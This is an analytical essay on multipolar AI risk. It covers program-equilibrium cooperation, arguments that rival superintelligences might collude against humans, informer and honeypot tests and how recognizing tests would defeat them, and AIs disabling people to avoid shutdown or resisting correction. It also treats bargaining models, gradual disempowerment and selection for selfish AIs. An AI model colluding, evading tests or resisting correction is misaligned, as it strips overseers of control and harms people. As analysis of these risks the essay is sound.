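Suppose each player in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma submits a program that can read the other program's source code before it acts. In a program equilibrium, neither player can do better by submitting a different program. The simplest cooperative example is CliqueBot, which cooperates if the other program is identical to itself and otherwise defects. With the payoffs above, two CliqueBots get 2 each, while a player that switches to any other program gets at most 0.

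Cooperation that depends on two programs having identical code breaks easily. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that adding a comment to one copy, which doesn't affect how the code runs, would make the copies defect against each other. AIs from different developers would never cooperate on this basis.

Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, describe a more flexible program called FairBot, which cooperates if and only if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it. Nothing can exploit FairBot, as long as its proofs are sound. It is less obvious what happens when two FairBots meet, since each is waiting for proof about the other. The answer comes from a result in logic called Löb's theorem:

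1. Let A be the statement that both FairBots cooperate.
2. If a proof of A exists, each FairBot will find it and cooperate, which makes A true.
3. The FairBots' logical system can therefore prove that if A is provable, then A is true.
4. According to Löb's theorem, any system that can prove this about a statement can also prove the statement itself.
5. A proof of A therefore exists, so both FairBots find it and cooperate.

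The two programs can be written in different programming languages and even use somewhat different systems of logic. They need enough computing power to find the proof, but not a shared history, shared goals or affection for each other.

Programs can also simulate each other instead of proving theorems. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) describes a program that usually simulates its opponent and copies its action, but a small fraction of the time cooperates without running a simulation. If that fraction is 5%, two such programs produce a chain of about 20 simulations. With three players, each simulation would start 1.9 new ones on average, and the number would grow exponentially, so a method that works for two AIs may fail for a larger group.

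Duclaux and colleagues tested how much programs need to know about each other to cooperate, using a prisoner's dilemma with eight simple programs. They varied how much of the uncertainty about its opponent's identity each program could remove, and how confident it had to be before it cooperated. When programs had to be 80% confident, removing 47% of the uncertainty produced only defection, but at 48% full cooperation became stable and every simulated population reached it. When they had to be 50% confident, removing between 7% and 14% was enough, depending on the type of information. Programs that had to be certain needed complete information.

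The exact thresholds apply only to these eight programs. But if real systems also have a sharp threshold, a small leak of information between AIs could have a large effect, and a developer testing just below the threshold might see no collusion.

Current language models can reason about short programs of this kind. The best ones scored above 85% on a test of this skill in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025). Reading another language model is much harder, because its behavior comes from billions of numbers rather than a few lines of code.

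People would be at a serious disadvantage in this game. A person who cannot read the other players' code has to treat them all alike. Barasz and colleagues also describe PrudentBot, which cooperates with FairBot but takes advantage of anyone who would cooperate with everybody. A person who always cooperated would get −1 against it, and one who always defected would get 0. FairBot would cooperate with the trusting person only if it could prove that the person would cooperate, and people have no source code to read. Humans do have some commitment devices, since Duclaux and colleagues count constitutions and company bylaws, but these are much easier to break than a program.

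### Yudkowsky and Soares on leaving humans out

Yudkowsky and Soares build on this difference. They don't assume that several superintelligences will exist, and think it plausible that one will dominate the rest. If there are several, their argument runs as follows:

1. AIs of similar power would rather respect each other's property than fight over it.
2. They could enforce an agreement by inspecting one another's minds, by redesigning themselves to be easier to inspect, or by jointly building a new AI that represents them all.
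3. Humans could not join, because they could neither design a trustworthy mind themselves nor tell an honest proposal from a trap.
4. Humans could not put up much of a fight either, so the AIs would give up little by leaving them out.
5. The AIs would therefore divide the resources among themselves, including those that now belong to people.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI could rob humans without getting a reputation as a thief among other AIs, just as nobody distrusts a farmer for taking eggs from a hen. An AI could consistently respect other AIs' property and ignore people's. They compare human ownership in such a world to a city whose laws give mice most of the property and all the big decisions. One can predict that the mice will lose power, even without knowing how or when.

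*What if we made AIs debate, compete with, or oversee each other?* compares rewarding AIs for informing on each other to a few children who nominally govern a city of sociopaths and pay from a treasure chest for reports of plots. The payments work only until the sociopaths can take the chest. It argues that the danger is greatest if people use misaligned AIs to work out how to build an aligned superintelligence. Success would permanently end those AIs' hopes, so they would search especially hard for a way to join forces.

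*A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* reaches a similar conclusion without relying on mind reading. It argues that powerful parties that hate each other often exploit weaker ones together, because they can negotiate with each other faster and more precisely than anyone can with the weaker parties. Its main example is a tribe that tries to play two colonizing nations off against each other. The nations talk constantly, see through the scheme, and agree on terms without consulting the tribe.

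There is some historical precedent for rivals cooperating against weaker parties. At the Berlin Conference of 1884–85, rival European powers agreed on rules for claiming African territory, and no African state took part. But the powers still competed with each other, and Ethiopia bought modern rifles from competing European suppliers and used them to defeat Italy in 1896.

Yudkowsky and Soares's argument depends most on its fourth step, because AIs that still needed people, or feared what they could do, would have a reason to include them in any agreement even if people could verify nothing. The speed of change also matters, because AI systems that became superintelligent gradually would do so within human courts and contracts, and abandoning rules that everyone already relies on is disruptive. AIs that could negotiate quickly might still agree on new rules that would take effect once humans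 had lost power.

### Informers and the coup analogy

A dictator can survive among disloyal officers if each fears that the others will report a plot. Officers planning a coup have to approach other people, and anyone they approach can report them for a reward. People who hope to control several AIs are in a similar position to the dictator, since they don't need every AI to be loyal.

A conspiracy among AIs that decide independently becomes much harder to keep secret as it grows. If each member has a 5% chance of informing, a plot among 20 AIs has about a 36% chance (0.95^20) of staying secret, and a plot among 100 has only about a 0.6% chance. If the 100 members are copies that all make the same decision, the chance of secrecy is still 95%. A conspiracy among many different AIs is therefore much more fragile than one among many instances of the same AI.

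The analogy with officers plotting against a dictator is too optimistic in some respects. AIs might be able to check whether they can trust each other, whereas officers have to guess. People may also be unable to judge one AI's report about another, as a dictator can judge an informer's. And a coup can succeed without every officer's help, since many wait to see who wins.

In other respects, developers are better off than a dictator. They can test the same AI with thousands of fake invitations to conspire, erasing its memory after each one. If only one invitation in a hundred is real, joining is worthwhile only if the AI would gain more than 99 times as much from a real plot as it would lose by failing a test. This protection would disappear if the AI could reliably recognize the tests.

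Many dictators eventually fall to a coup, so even good protection against coups may only delay one. That delay could be enough if people used it to build AIs that did not want to overthrow humans.

A reader commenting on the *Common-Sense Case* argues that some AIs would inform on others because they were at least partly aligned with people, rather than for money. These AIs would form a natural coalition around human interests, as the Allies did around democracy in the Second World War, and the other AIs would have to form a coalition against them. Like other arguments that rely on some systems being aligned, this one fails if all the systems share the same flaw.

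### Disagreements and forged code

Deals between AIs could also fail for reasons unrelated to humans. An AI that pursued its goals to the extreme might care about even a small difference between its goals and a partner's. Small variations in training could produce such differences, much as people with similar genes and upbringings still disagree about what matters.

AIs with different goals could still cooperate by building a successor that gives some weight to each one's goals and handing over their resources to it. They would have to agree on the weights, and each would have a reason to exaggerate its strength to get a larger weight. The *Common-Sense Case* concedes that any of them might also try to sabotage the successor during its construction, but expects superintelligences to manage at least as well as humans do with treaties. If they failed, the result could be an open conflict that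 endangers people too.

A more basic problem is that an AI can show its partner one program and run another. Duclaux and colleagues prove that if neither player randomizes and both can switch to any action without the other's program detecting the change, the possible outcomes are the same as in the ordinary game. In the prisoner's dilemma, both players then defect. Reading a partner's code therefore supports cooperation only if the reader can confirm that the partner is actually running it.

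AIs from rival companies would find it difficult to conspire against humans at present, because they would need to be open with one another while hiding their plans from the people who run them. Companies guard their models' weights closely, so a competitor's AI usually sees only what a model writes. The model's developer can also inspect its weights, test it in private and monitor its messages. Any method that let two AIs prove their honesty to each other might also let their owners check them. A person could also pose as an AI to find out what other AIs were planning.

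Yudkowsky and Soares would answer that a superintelligence could understand another mind from evidence humans cannot interpret, so access alone would not keep people ahead. They may be right about systems far beyond today's. For less capable systems, developers can make it harder for rival AIs to verify each other by keeping each system's weights secret from the others, limiting what else the systems can learn about each other, and using the developers' own inspection tools first.

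## What humans can bargain for when AIs compete

Rival AIs could benefit people without caring about them, just as a worker with two job offers can ask for more than a worker with one. Suppose there are several misaligned AIs, each too strong for humans to overpower, that neither fight one another nor conspire. Whether people would get better terms from them than from a single AI depends on people's leverage, meaning what they can withhold from an AI, or the harm they can do to it, if bargaining fails.

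### AIs that people can leave

Thompson models an AI that puts no value on human welfare but wants something people produce, such as zinc. It can buy the zinc or steal it. If a government can punish theft, and people would lose less by punishing it than from the theft itself, the AI expects punishment and buys the zinc.

In a harder case, the AI is too strong to punish, but equally strong rivals control nearby areas. If the local AI steals everything, people can move part of their zinc production to a rival's area. The AI can prevent this by taking less, which Thompson calls skimming. The table shows what the AI earns in each period, using illustrative numbers that fit his assumptions.

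| What happens | Symbol | AI's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| The AI steals everything | S | 10 |
| The AI skims, and people stay | T | 6 |
| The AI takes what is left after people have moved | s | 2 |
| The AI buys at the market price | E | 1 |

The AI never buys, because skimming always earns it more. It chooses between skimming in every period and stealing everything once, after which people leave for good. The choice depends on its discount factor, δ, the value it places today on one unit received a period later. Skimming forever is worth T/(1 − δ), and stealing is worth S + δs/(1 − δ). The AI therefore skims if δ(S − s) ≥ S − T.

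With the numbers in the table, the AI skims if its discount factor, δ, is at least 0.5. When δ is 0.9, skimming is worth 60 to the AI and stealing is worth 28. When δ is 0.3, skimming is worth 8.6 and stealing 10.9.

Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient, because it can back itself up and has no natural lifespan. He warns against building AIs that care only about the near future, as some safety researchers propose. Such AIs might be less likely to seek power, but a powerful one would have more reason to steal.

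In this model, stronger competition does not always help people. If the rivals take very little, the local AI has to skim less to keep people from leaving, which makes stealing everything more tempting. If its income from skimming fell from 6 to 3, it would need a discount factor of at least 0.875 to keep skimming. Competition can also make an AI less patient, because it has less reason to protect future income from an area it might lose to a rival. With a discount factor of 0.9 and the original numbers, it would switch to stealing if its chance of losing the area rose above about 44% per period.

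### A single AI with a lasting interest

A single AI with no rivals might also limit what it takes. Thompson borrows this argument from the economist Mancur Olson, who explained why a secure autocrat taxes people instead of robbing them. If the AI takes everything, people have no reason to produce much next year, and its income falls. It therefore taxes them if it is patient enough to meet the same condition as before, δ(S − s) ≥ S − T.

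Competition still helps people in two ways. An AI with rivals can take no more than people would lose by leaving it, whereas a single AI can take as much as it likes as long as they keep producing. People can also switch to a rival if the AI is impatient. But a single AI may be more patient because it faces no threat from rivals.

Thompson's last case is an AI with only one chance to take from people, perhaps because many AIs have competing claims on the same output. People can respond by producing only what they need to live, which leaves no zinc to steal. The AI then has to pay for zinc in advance or leave them alone. If the zinc is worth 4 to the AI and ignoring people is worth 3, it pays as long as its discount factor for the wait for the zinc is at least 0.75.

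Thompson ranks the four cases from best to worst for human welfare:

| Case | If the AI is patient | If the AI is impatient |
|---|---|---|
| 1. A government can punish theft | The AI buys | The AI buys |
| 2. People can leave for a rival | The AI skims | People lose everything once, then a rival skims |
| 3. A single AI has a lasting interest in human output | The AI taxes | People lose everything in every period |
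| 4. An AI has one chance to take | The AI pays in advance | People live at subsistence level |

The payoffs do not clearly support ranking the fourth case last, because people in that case either sell their zinc or live undisturbed in poverty. The case looks worse if the AI can force people to work, since they could then no longer protect themselves by refusing to produce. Thompson considers slavery only under an AI that has a lasting interest in its slaves, and so a reason to feed, educate and heal them.

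### Whether people could leave

The threat to leave works only if the local AI cannot stop people from going. An AI too strong for any government to punish could probably close a border, and that might take fewer resources than skimming. Roughly three million people left East Germany before its government built the Berlin Wall in 1961. The government then kept the rest by force and did not have to match conditions in the West. Thompson accepts that people who cannot flee are in the same position as people under a single AI, and that collusion between the AIs would have the same effect.

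People who leave also cannot take farmland, mines or houses with them, and in Thompson's model only part of zinc production moves. He treats humanity as one player, but the AI would lose almost nothing if one family left. Many people would have to leave, or credibly threaten to, before the AI changed its behavior.

If AIs compete mainly as suppliers, humans might not have to move physically to switch from one to another. A company can already switch from one developer's model to another's without moving its offices. But switching protects the company's property only if the new AI can keep the old one from seizing it.

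A rival AI also has to want the people who leave. Thompson suggests three reasons a rival might take less from people: it needs less of the zinc they produce, it is more benevolent, or it is better at stealing. A rival that needs little zinc has little reason to welcome and defend the people who produce it, and relying on a benevolent rival requires alignment again. Being able to leave therefore helps people most when several AIs need what people produce.

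### When AIs stop needing people

*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) models how much AIs must need people for a bargain to leave humans at least as well off as they were before AI. The bargain divides one unit of resources. An AI's independence, t, is the fraction of its full productivity that it would keep without human labor, institutions and infrastructure, so an AI with t = 1 does not need people at all.

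If people get a share x of the resources, their payoff is 1 − e^(−sx), where s now measures how productive the resources are in human hands. Before AI, people had all the resources and s was 1. If AI raises s to 4, people need only a quarter of the resources to be as well off as before, because sx is still 1.

Suppose people also need a share of at least 0.1 to keep supplying what the AI depends on. An AI that does not care about them compares two options:

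- If it works without people and keeps all the resources, it produces a fraction t of its maximum.
- If it gives people a share x of at least 0.1, it produces a fraction 1 − x.

The AI gains from a deal only if x is less than 1 − t. People need x to be at least 1/4, so exchange can meet that need only while t is below 0.75. This limit does not depend on how capable the AI is, because greater capability increases what it can produce with people and without them in the same proportion.

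A deal may leave people worse off even when t is low, because the AI can offer less than it would be willing to give. If the AI has all the bargaining power, it gives people only enough to keep them working, or as much as they would have if bargaining failed, whichever is more.

### What competition does to the price

Competition between AIs can give humans bargaining power. Mohseni considers a case where several AIs bid to work with the human population, which can work with only one of them. Each AI raises its offer until it would do just as well without people. The winning offer is then 1 − t, the full value of human cooperation.

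The table shows what his formulas give for the example above if we assume that people would lose half their pre-AI payoff when bargaining fails. A figure of 100% means that people are as well off as they were before AI.

| AI's independence, t | Human payoff with one AI that has all the bargaining power | Human payoff with competing AIs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 52% | 152% |
| 0.5 | 52% | 137% |
| 0.7 | 52% | 111% |
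| 0.75 | 52% | 100% |
| 0.8 | 52% | 87% |
| 0.9 | 52% | 52% |

Competition among AIs greatly improves humans' bargaining position while the AIs depend on people, but this benefit disappears as the AIs become independent. Adding more competitors does not prevent this, because no AI will offer more for human cooperation than the cooperation is worth to it, and that value falls to zero as the AIs approach full independence (t approaches 1). Copies of one model, or several AIs run by the same developer, may not bid against each other at all.

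Mohseni also solved the model for 16,384 combinations of assumptions. A deal that made both sides better off was possible in 62% of them, but bargaining with a single AI that did not care about people produced one in only 37%. The AI's bargaining power accounts for the difference, so rival bidders could help most where a deal was possible but not reached. The percentages depend on the ranges he chose and are not probabilities.

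Competition among people, by contrast, reduces their leverage. If several similar groups can supply what the AIs need, the groups undercut one another until each is no better off than it would be without a deal. Countries that compete to host data centers could weaken their own position this way. To keep their leverage, suppliers have to act together or control something the AIs cannot get elsewhere.

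Even then, the benefits may go to only a few people. In one of Mohseni's examples, 5% of the population controls the chips and other supplies the AI depends on. This group stays at least as well off as before AI until t is about 0.92, even if the AI does not care about anyone. Everyone else needs the AI to care about them much earlier. The gap arises because Mohseni assumes the majority has less bargaining power and more to lose from a conflict.

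People can also have leverage over an AI that does not need them if they can damage it. When t is 1 and people need a quarter of the resources, they must be able to destroy more than a quarter of what the AI could produce. The same threat becomes less effective as the AI grows, because damage worth 1 unit is half the output of an AI that produces 2 units but only 1% of the output of one that produces 100.

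Mohseni assumes, but does not prove, that AIs will become more independent of people as they become more capable. AIs may continue to need people if new tasks that only people can do keep appearing. His more pessimistic conclusions also assume that AIs want the resources people have. An AI that no longer needed people could leave them alone, and they would be no worse off. But an AI could also harm people without attacking them, by outbidding them for land and energy.

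### Rights that would let AIs trade

People and AIs can trade only if each can trust the other to keep its side of the deal. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) proposes giving AIs the legal rights to make contracts, own property and sue for harm, which companies already have. Today, the company that owns an AI can delete it at any time and take whatever it earns.

Salib and Goldstein argue that the present arrangement encourages conflict between humans and AIs. A company has a reason to shut down or retrain a misaligned AI, so the AI has a reason to disable people first. In their model, each side can attack or leave the other alone. Each gets a payoff of 1,000 if both attack and 3,000 if neither does. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. Each side therefore does better by attacking, whatever the other does, even though both would be better off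 if neither attacked.

Salib and Goldstein think a right not to be deleted would be too fragile to solve this problem. People could still make an AI with this right work mostly for them. But the AI would obey rather than rebel only if it got more than 1,000, and people would use the AI rather than leave it alone only if they got more than 3,000. Both conditions can be met if the total is 5,000, but not if it is 3,999. People would also give something up by respecting this right, so an AI would have reason to doubt that they would keep doing so.

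Humans and AIs can both gain from trade. For example, an AI could design a vaccine in return for computing power. If each trade is worth 3 to each side and a successful attack is worth 5,000 to the attacker, 1,667 trades are worth more than the attack. Salib and Goldstein rely on many small contracts that would make peace more profitable than war. They do not suggest a contract that simply bans attacks, because there might be no court left to enforce it after a successful attack.

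The figure of 1,667 assumes that a trade in the distant future is worth as much as one today. Salib and Goldstein write that discounting the future would generally just mean that more trades were needed. But if each trade is worth a fraction δ of the one before, their total value cannot exceed 3/(1 − δ). For the total to pass 5,000, δ must be above 0.9994. With one trade a day, peace can be the better choice if the AI discounts the future by less than about 20% a year. With one trade a year, the limit is about 0.06%. Their argument therefore works best if people and AIs trade often. Even then, a side that expects an attack does better by attacking, so each must believe that the other prefers peace.

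The model treats all AIs as a single player, so it does not show that competition between AIs improves the terms. But the rights could make such competition possible, because AIs cannot bid for human work unless they own something to pay with. Without these rights, the companies that own the AIs would bid instead.

Salib and Goldstein think people could have something to sell even after AIs surpass them at every task. Suppose an AI wants to find as many prime numbers as possible, and a shortage of chips limits its progress. It could use robots to maintain its servers, but then it couldn't use the chips controlling those robots to search for primes. It might find more primes by paying people to do the maintenance, since people don't need AI chips to live. If energy were the limit instead, people would compete with the AI for the resource it values most, and it would have an incentive to seize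 the energy and let them starve.

Economists call this comparative advantage, and it is not enough to keep people as well off as before. Mohseni points out that it leaves human work with some value, but this may be less than people need. When t is 0.8, for example, AIs still gain from human help, but even competing AIs will give up at most a fifth of the resources for it.

Salib and Goldstein limit their argument to AIs that would take a real risk by fighting humanity. They think this could include some superintelligent systems, but not those so powerful that they "may simply not need anything from humans". They accept that contracts would not protect people from an AI that could win a war with almost no losses and had no use for human work.

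### Living on what people own

People without useful skills can still live off what they own. Robin Hanson, an economist quoted in Foresight Institute's *Prefer Law To Values*, compares choosing future robots to choosing a country to retire in. Retirees have few skills to offer, so they mostly need the country to respect their property rights. He argues that if robots use the same law with people as they use to keep the peace among themselves, humanity's "retirement income" should buy a comfortable place in a very rich world. *Chalmers Reply #2*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, similarly recommends using the same or similar institutions to keep the peace among robots and between robots and people.

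This argument depends on there being several AIs, because AIs that trade and invest with one another need property law, while a single ruler may not. The argument also avoids the limit in Mohseni's model, because people can collect rent and dividends even if their work is worthless. If people owned 1% of an economy a thousand times the size of today's, their share would be ten times the size of today's economy.

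The law would protect people only if the AIs found it difficult or disadvantageous to exclude them. Yudkowsky and Soares expect excluding them to be easy. *Won't AIs need the rule of law?* notes that people did not respect the property of dodos and, until fairly recently, often did not respect the property of people from other cultures.

Salib and Goldstein cite a historical case that partly supports both sides. The Portuguese Inquisition confiscated the wealth of merchants it suspected of secretly practicing Judaism. Lenders could not recover their loans to merchants who had been imprisoned, and foreigners became reluctant to do business with Portuguese traders. Robbing one group therefore harmed others who had contracts with it, which is consistent with Hanson's argument. But the confiscations continued despite the damage to Portuguese trade.

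Hanson's proposal would probably work better if human and AI property were closely mixed. If people owned shares in the same companies as AIs, and AIs held loans that people had to repay, taking human property would cost some AIs money. Those AIs would then have a reason to defend people's rights in court. That reason would be weaker if other AIs could compensate them, and it might also weaken over time if people gradually sold their assets to pay for food and energy.

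Mohseni doubts that law can protect people once they have no leverage. Someone has to enforce the law, and if the enforcer is an AI, people's protection depends on whether that AI cares about them. A rule built into the AIs could work, but he counts that as a form of alignment.

### Several AIs that care a little

AIs that cared somewhat about human welfare might give people resources without getting anything in return. Several such AIs would not necessarily give more than one would. Mohseni shows that each may leave the giving to the others, because a gift from one satisfies all the AIs that want people to do well. Economists call this kind of shared benefit a public good.

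Suppose two AIs that no longer need people each control half of all resources. The first gives human welfare a weight of 95% and its own goal a weight of 5%. The second gives human welfare a weight of 85%. If all the resources could produce 10 units of either AI's goal, and s is 4 as before, Mohseni's formulas imply the following:

1. The first AI wants people to have about 51% of the resources, and the second wants them to have about 20%.
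2. The first AI gives people its entire half. The second gives nothing, because people already have more than it wants.
3. The second AI keeps its resources and invests them, so it grows. The first keeps nothing, so its share of the total shrinks.
4. The human share falls until it reaches 20%, at which point the second AI begins to contribute.

People end up with less than the 25% they need to be as well off as before, even though one of the AIs cares about them a great deal. With that AI alone, they would have had 51%. An AI acting alone would need to put a weight of at least 87% on people to give them enough, or about 98.5% if AIs became ten times as capable. The exact weights depend on the units used to measure the AIs' goals, so only the increase with capability is meaningful. More generally, Mohseni finds that one AI below the required weight is enough to reduce the human share to what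 people need or less. He also finds that less caring versions of an AI can spread faster unless somebody reliably penalizes them.

A caring AI might do two things that the model leaves out. It might invest first and give later so that it does not fall behind, whereas the AI in the model decides what to give one period at a time. It might also use its resources to make the other AI contribute, as governments do with taxpayers. Either could help people, but investing first would leave them with less in the meantime.

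### Good terms without control

Humans could get good terms from competing AIs without controlling them. The people in Thompson's second case can choose which AI takes part of their output, but they cannot keep all of it. Hanson's retirees could be very rich and still have no influence over what the robots do.

Salib and Goldstein propose that humans deliberately give up some control over AIs. An AI that could sue for harm and keep its earnings would be safer from deletion, and they think this would make it less likely to attack. They would not let AIs copy or improve themselves freely, and they oppose broad privacy rights for AIs because people need to know what AIs can do. They also suggest that an AI should keep its rights only if it doesn't use its wealth to become more dangerous. People would have to be able to enforce these limits.

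Control may be harder to bargain for than food or medicine because an AI that values its goal has a reason to resist correction. Mohseni calculates how much an AI with all the bargaining power must care about people before it will accept their control. Suppose people value control and consumption equally, and the AI would otherwise achieve its goal completely. If people with full control have a 10% chance of correcting the AI, the AI must give human welfare a weight of at least 17%. If the chance is 90%, the weight must be at least 64%. It is therefore harder to get an AI to accept more effective oversight.

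People who can still stop AI development could use that power to get better terms for later. In one of Mohseni's examples, an AI that does not care about people would soon become more independent and gain bargaining power. People expect a worse deal afterward, so they stop the change in 65% of the situations he tests, even though both sides could have gained from continuing. The AI could avoid this by promising people a larger share, but they would need a way to enforce the promise once it was stronger. Mohseni recommends building ways to enforce such promises while people can still halt development, because any later agreement would reflect the AI's greater bargaining power.

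## How competition shifts decisions and resources from humans to AIs

People could also lose control without bargaining over it at all. No AI would have to rebel, collude with other AIs or fight a war. Companies and governments would simply hand over one decision after another, each time for a sensible reason:

1. A company lets its AI agents act without waiting for a person to approve each step. It works faster, and its costs fall.
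2. It takes customers from competitors that still wait for approval.
3. Those competitors copy it or shrink.
4. Most business now moves too fast for people to follow. A company that brings back human approval falls behind, even if every company would prefer that all of them did so.

Suppose a company's agents can finish 50 tasks a day, each worth one unit of profit, but its only human reviewer can check just ten. With full review, the company earns 10 units a day. Without it, the company earns 50, minus the cost of any mistakes the reviewer would have caught. If 2% of the tasks contain a mistake, skipping review is more profitable unless the average mistake costs more than 40 units. If the agents improve and only 0.2% of tasks contain a mistake, the reviewer becomes harder to justify, because the average mistake would have to cost more than 400 units.

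The company could hire four more reviewers, but it would pay wages that its rivals do not. Or it could ask its reviewer to check only the ten riskiest tasks, so human review would probably become rarer long before it disappeared. But the company considers only its own losses, so if customers or the public suffer most of the harm from a mistake, it will drop review too early, much as developers in a race cut back on testing before release.

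People can delegate a decision and still control it. A restaurant owner who hires a manager, for example, can still fire the manager. People lose control when nobody could bear the losses from taking a decision back alone, or when nobody remembers how to make it.

### Bostrom's economy of machine workers

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom imagines a competitive, multipolar economy with little regulation and strong property rights, in which cheap machines can do almost any job. According to *Superintelligence 17*, a summary of the chapter for an online reading group, human wages would fall to about the price of the machines that could replace people. If a machine does a job for $1 an hour, no employer has a reason to pay a person more for the same work, even if nobody can live on that wage. All the income would go to the owners of capital, including those who own the AI systems.

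Bostrom compares human workers to horses. Machines such as carriages made horses more useful for a long time, until cars and tractors replaced most of them. Unlike horses, people can own capital. Bostrom expects the economy to grow so much that people who kept their capital would become enormously rich without earning wages. Taxes or charity could make everyone else rich too, at little cost to the owners.

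He also warns about population growth. If every new AI received resources from a common pool, the AIs that copied themselves most would make up a growing share of the population, until few resources were left for each AI. Copying is so fast that this could happen much sooner than it would with people. One remedy would be to require whoever creates an AI to provide for it.

*Superintelligence 17* contrasts this with the view of the economist Tyler Cowen, who expects smart machines always to complement people. He thinks a doctor's job, for example, will become more like a therapist's or motivational coach's, and that people who work well with machines will be rich enough to pay others good wages for personal services. Bostrom partly agrees, suggesting in a passage reproduced in Afflictor's *Could A Similar Fate Befall The Human Species?* that customers might still prefer human athletes and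 artists. Such preferences could keep some people in work, but even well-paid jobs of this kind wouldn't let them decide how the economy runs.

In Bostrom's scenario, the owners might still make the decisions, even though their machines do the work. Property laws hold, and an owner can presumably tell a machine what to do.

### Critch's production web

*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, an essay by the AI researcher Andrew Critch, describes how even the owners could lose control. In its main story, companies buy software that helps managers make more profitable decisions. The software soon does most of the managing, and companies that don't use it fall behind. Automated companies in mining, construction, energy and manufacturing increasingly trade with one another, because they can agree on deals faster than any human-run company. Eventually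 they form a "production web" that needs nothing from companies outside it.

For a long time, people have little to complain about, because the web sells them excellent products at very low prices and workers who lose their jobs receive generous payments. But regulators cannot follow the companies' transactions, and the boards cannot tell whether the companies are still serving people or just keeping them content. By the time people realize that the web is using up resources that people need and machines don't, such as farmland and drinking water, they depend on it too much to shut it down.

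Critch calls the competition behind this story a "robust agent-agnostic process", meaning one that continues no matter which agents carry out its parts. If one company refuses to automate, another takes over its business. Removing any one company or AI would therefore change almost nothing, so it would be a mistake to look for the one that caused the disaster.

Competition alone may not produce the disaster. An aligned AI manager could join the same network, trade just as fast, and spend the profits on whatever the shareholders wanted. The harm could instead come from misaligned AI managers, whose training rewarded profitable habits rather than what the owners cared about. Or each company could serve its owners faithfully but damage water and air that everybody shares, so that its owners would gain little by stopping alone. Better alignment would solve the first problem, but the second requires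 an agreement or a law. Critch's story contains some of both, so it is hard to tell how much of the disaster is due to competition.

The story also requires people to keep failing to act for years while the damage grows. This is more plausible for slow, disputed harms than for a shortage of drinking water.

### Institutions that no longer need people

Governments could step in if they still had a reason to. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues question whether they would. As Mohseni summarizes their argument, states, economies and cultures have served human interests partly because they relied on human labor and thought. A government needs taxpayers, officials and soldiers, so it cannot neglect them all. A company has to offer workers enough to keep them. If AI systems can replace these people, governments and companies lose one reason to treat them well, even if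 constitutions and company charters stay the same.

Chin and colleagues note that in this account the economy, culture and the state could each, for different reasons, drift away from what people want. Drift in one could also make the others harder to correct. For example, voters might want to tax or restrict AI companies, but a government that got most of its revenue from those companies would hesitate to do so.

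Mohseni cites research showing that states that depend little on their citizens' taxes, such as those that live on natural resources, tend to be less accountable to them. Norway is an exception. It was already a stable democracy when it found oil and has remained one, which suggests that good institutions can survive when a state comes to depend less on taxes, if they are in place beforehand. But a fully automated state would not need people to staff its hospitals, police and army, as Norway still does.

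The owners Bostrom describes and the citizens Kulveit and colleagues describe could both be much richer than people today, at least at first. Kulveit and colleagues therefore distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people's share of influence shrinks while their lives may still improve, from absolute disempowerment, in which people end up with less than before. The researchers propose measuring how much influence people have lost, limiting the influence of AI systems and strengthening that of humans.

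### Hendrycks on natural selection

Competition could also change the AI systems themselves. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that they will evolve, because evolution by natural selection does not require genes or reproduction. It requires only three conditions, which he takes from the biologist Richard Lewontin:

- **Variation:** Individuals differ. Companies already use different AI systems and give them different goals and rules.
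- **Inheritance:** New versions resemble earlier ones. Developers modify existing models, and even when they train one from scratch, they reuse designs and data that worked before.
- **Differing success:** Some variants spread more than others. Customers buy more of the systems that work well, and competitors imitate them.

Hendrycks uses web browsers as an example of how a design can spread without anything resembling biological reproduction. Internet Explorer became slow and insecure, so people stopped using it. Microsoft replaced it with Edge, which uses the same underlying technology as its rival Chrome.

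He expects this process to favor selfish AIs, meaning ones whose behavior helps them spread at the expense of people, intentionally or not. Suppose one company tells its AI never to break the law and another tells its AI not to get caught. The second AI can do everything the first can, and can also break the law when it won't be caught, so it will tend to earn more. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) gives a less sinister example, an AI that helps people build more intelligent but less understandable successors. This counts as selfish because it reduces human control over how AI systems work.

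In Hendrycks's story, people check an AI's work carefully at first. After months or years without needing to correct it, they stop checking to save time, and then give it vaguer instructions, a bank account and the power to hire and fire. Once AIs design their own successors, people have little influence over the next generation, and a great many generations of AIs could pass in a human lifetime.

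However, the three conditions alone are too weak to support the conclusion. Dog breeding meets all of them and has mostly produced animals that obey people. The conditions make it likely that AI systems will evolve, but the direction depends on which traits help them spread.

### How fast a selfish variant could spread

A small advantage can be enough if it lasts. Suppose a new variant makes up 1% of the AI systems in use, and its numbers grow by a factor 1.1 times that of the others each period. The ratio of the new variant to the rest starts at 1 to 99 and increases by a factor of 1.1 each period.

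| Periods | New variant's share |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 25 | 10% |
| 49 | 52% |
| 73 | 91% |
| 97 | 99% |

The variant becomes the majority in about 49 periods, or roughly four years if a period is a month. For the first half of that time, it remains a small minority that people could easily overlook. A variant that starts a hundred times rarer, at 0.01%, would need about 97 periods, only about twice as long. The size of the advantage matters more, since with a 1% advantage the variant would need about 462 periods.

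Inspectors can cancel the advantage by shutting down one in eleven of the new systems every period, which keeps the variant's share at 1%. If they shut down only one in twenty, the variant still becomes the majority, but after about 105 periods instead of 49.

Mohseni derives a general condition of this kind. In his model, aligned variants leave people a share x of the resources they control, while misaligned variants keep everything. Each variant grows in proportion to what it keeps. Inspectors catch a misaligned variant with probability q and take away a fraction σ of its resources. Misaligned variants spread if the expected penalty, σq, is less than x. The more that aligned AIs leave to people, the larger this penalty must be for alignment to last. If aligned AIs leave people a quarter of the resources and a misaligned AI loses half of its own when caught, inspectors have to catch at least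 half of the misaligned ones.

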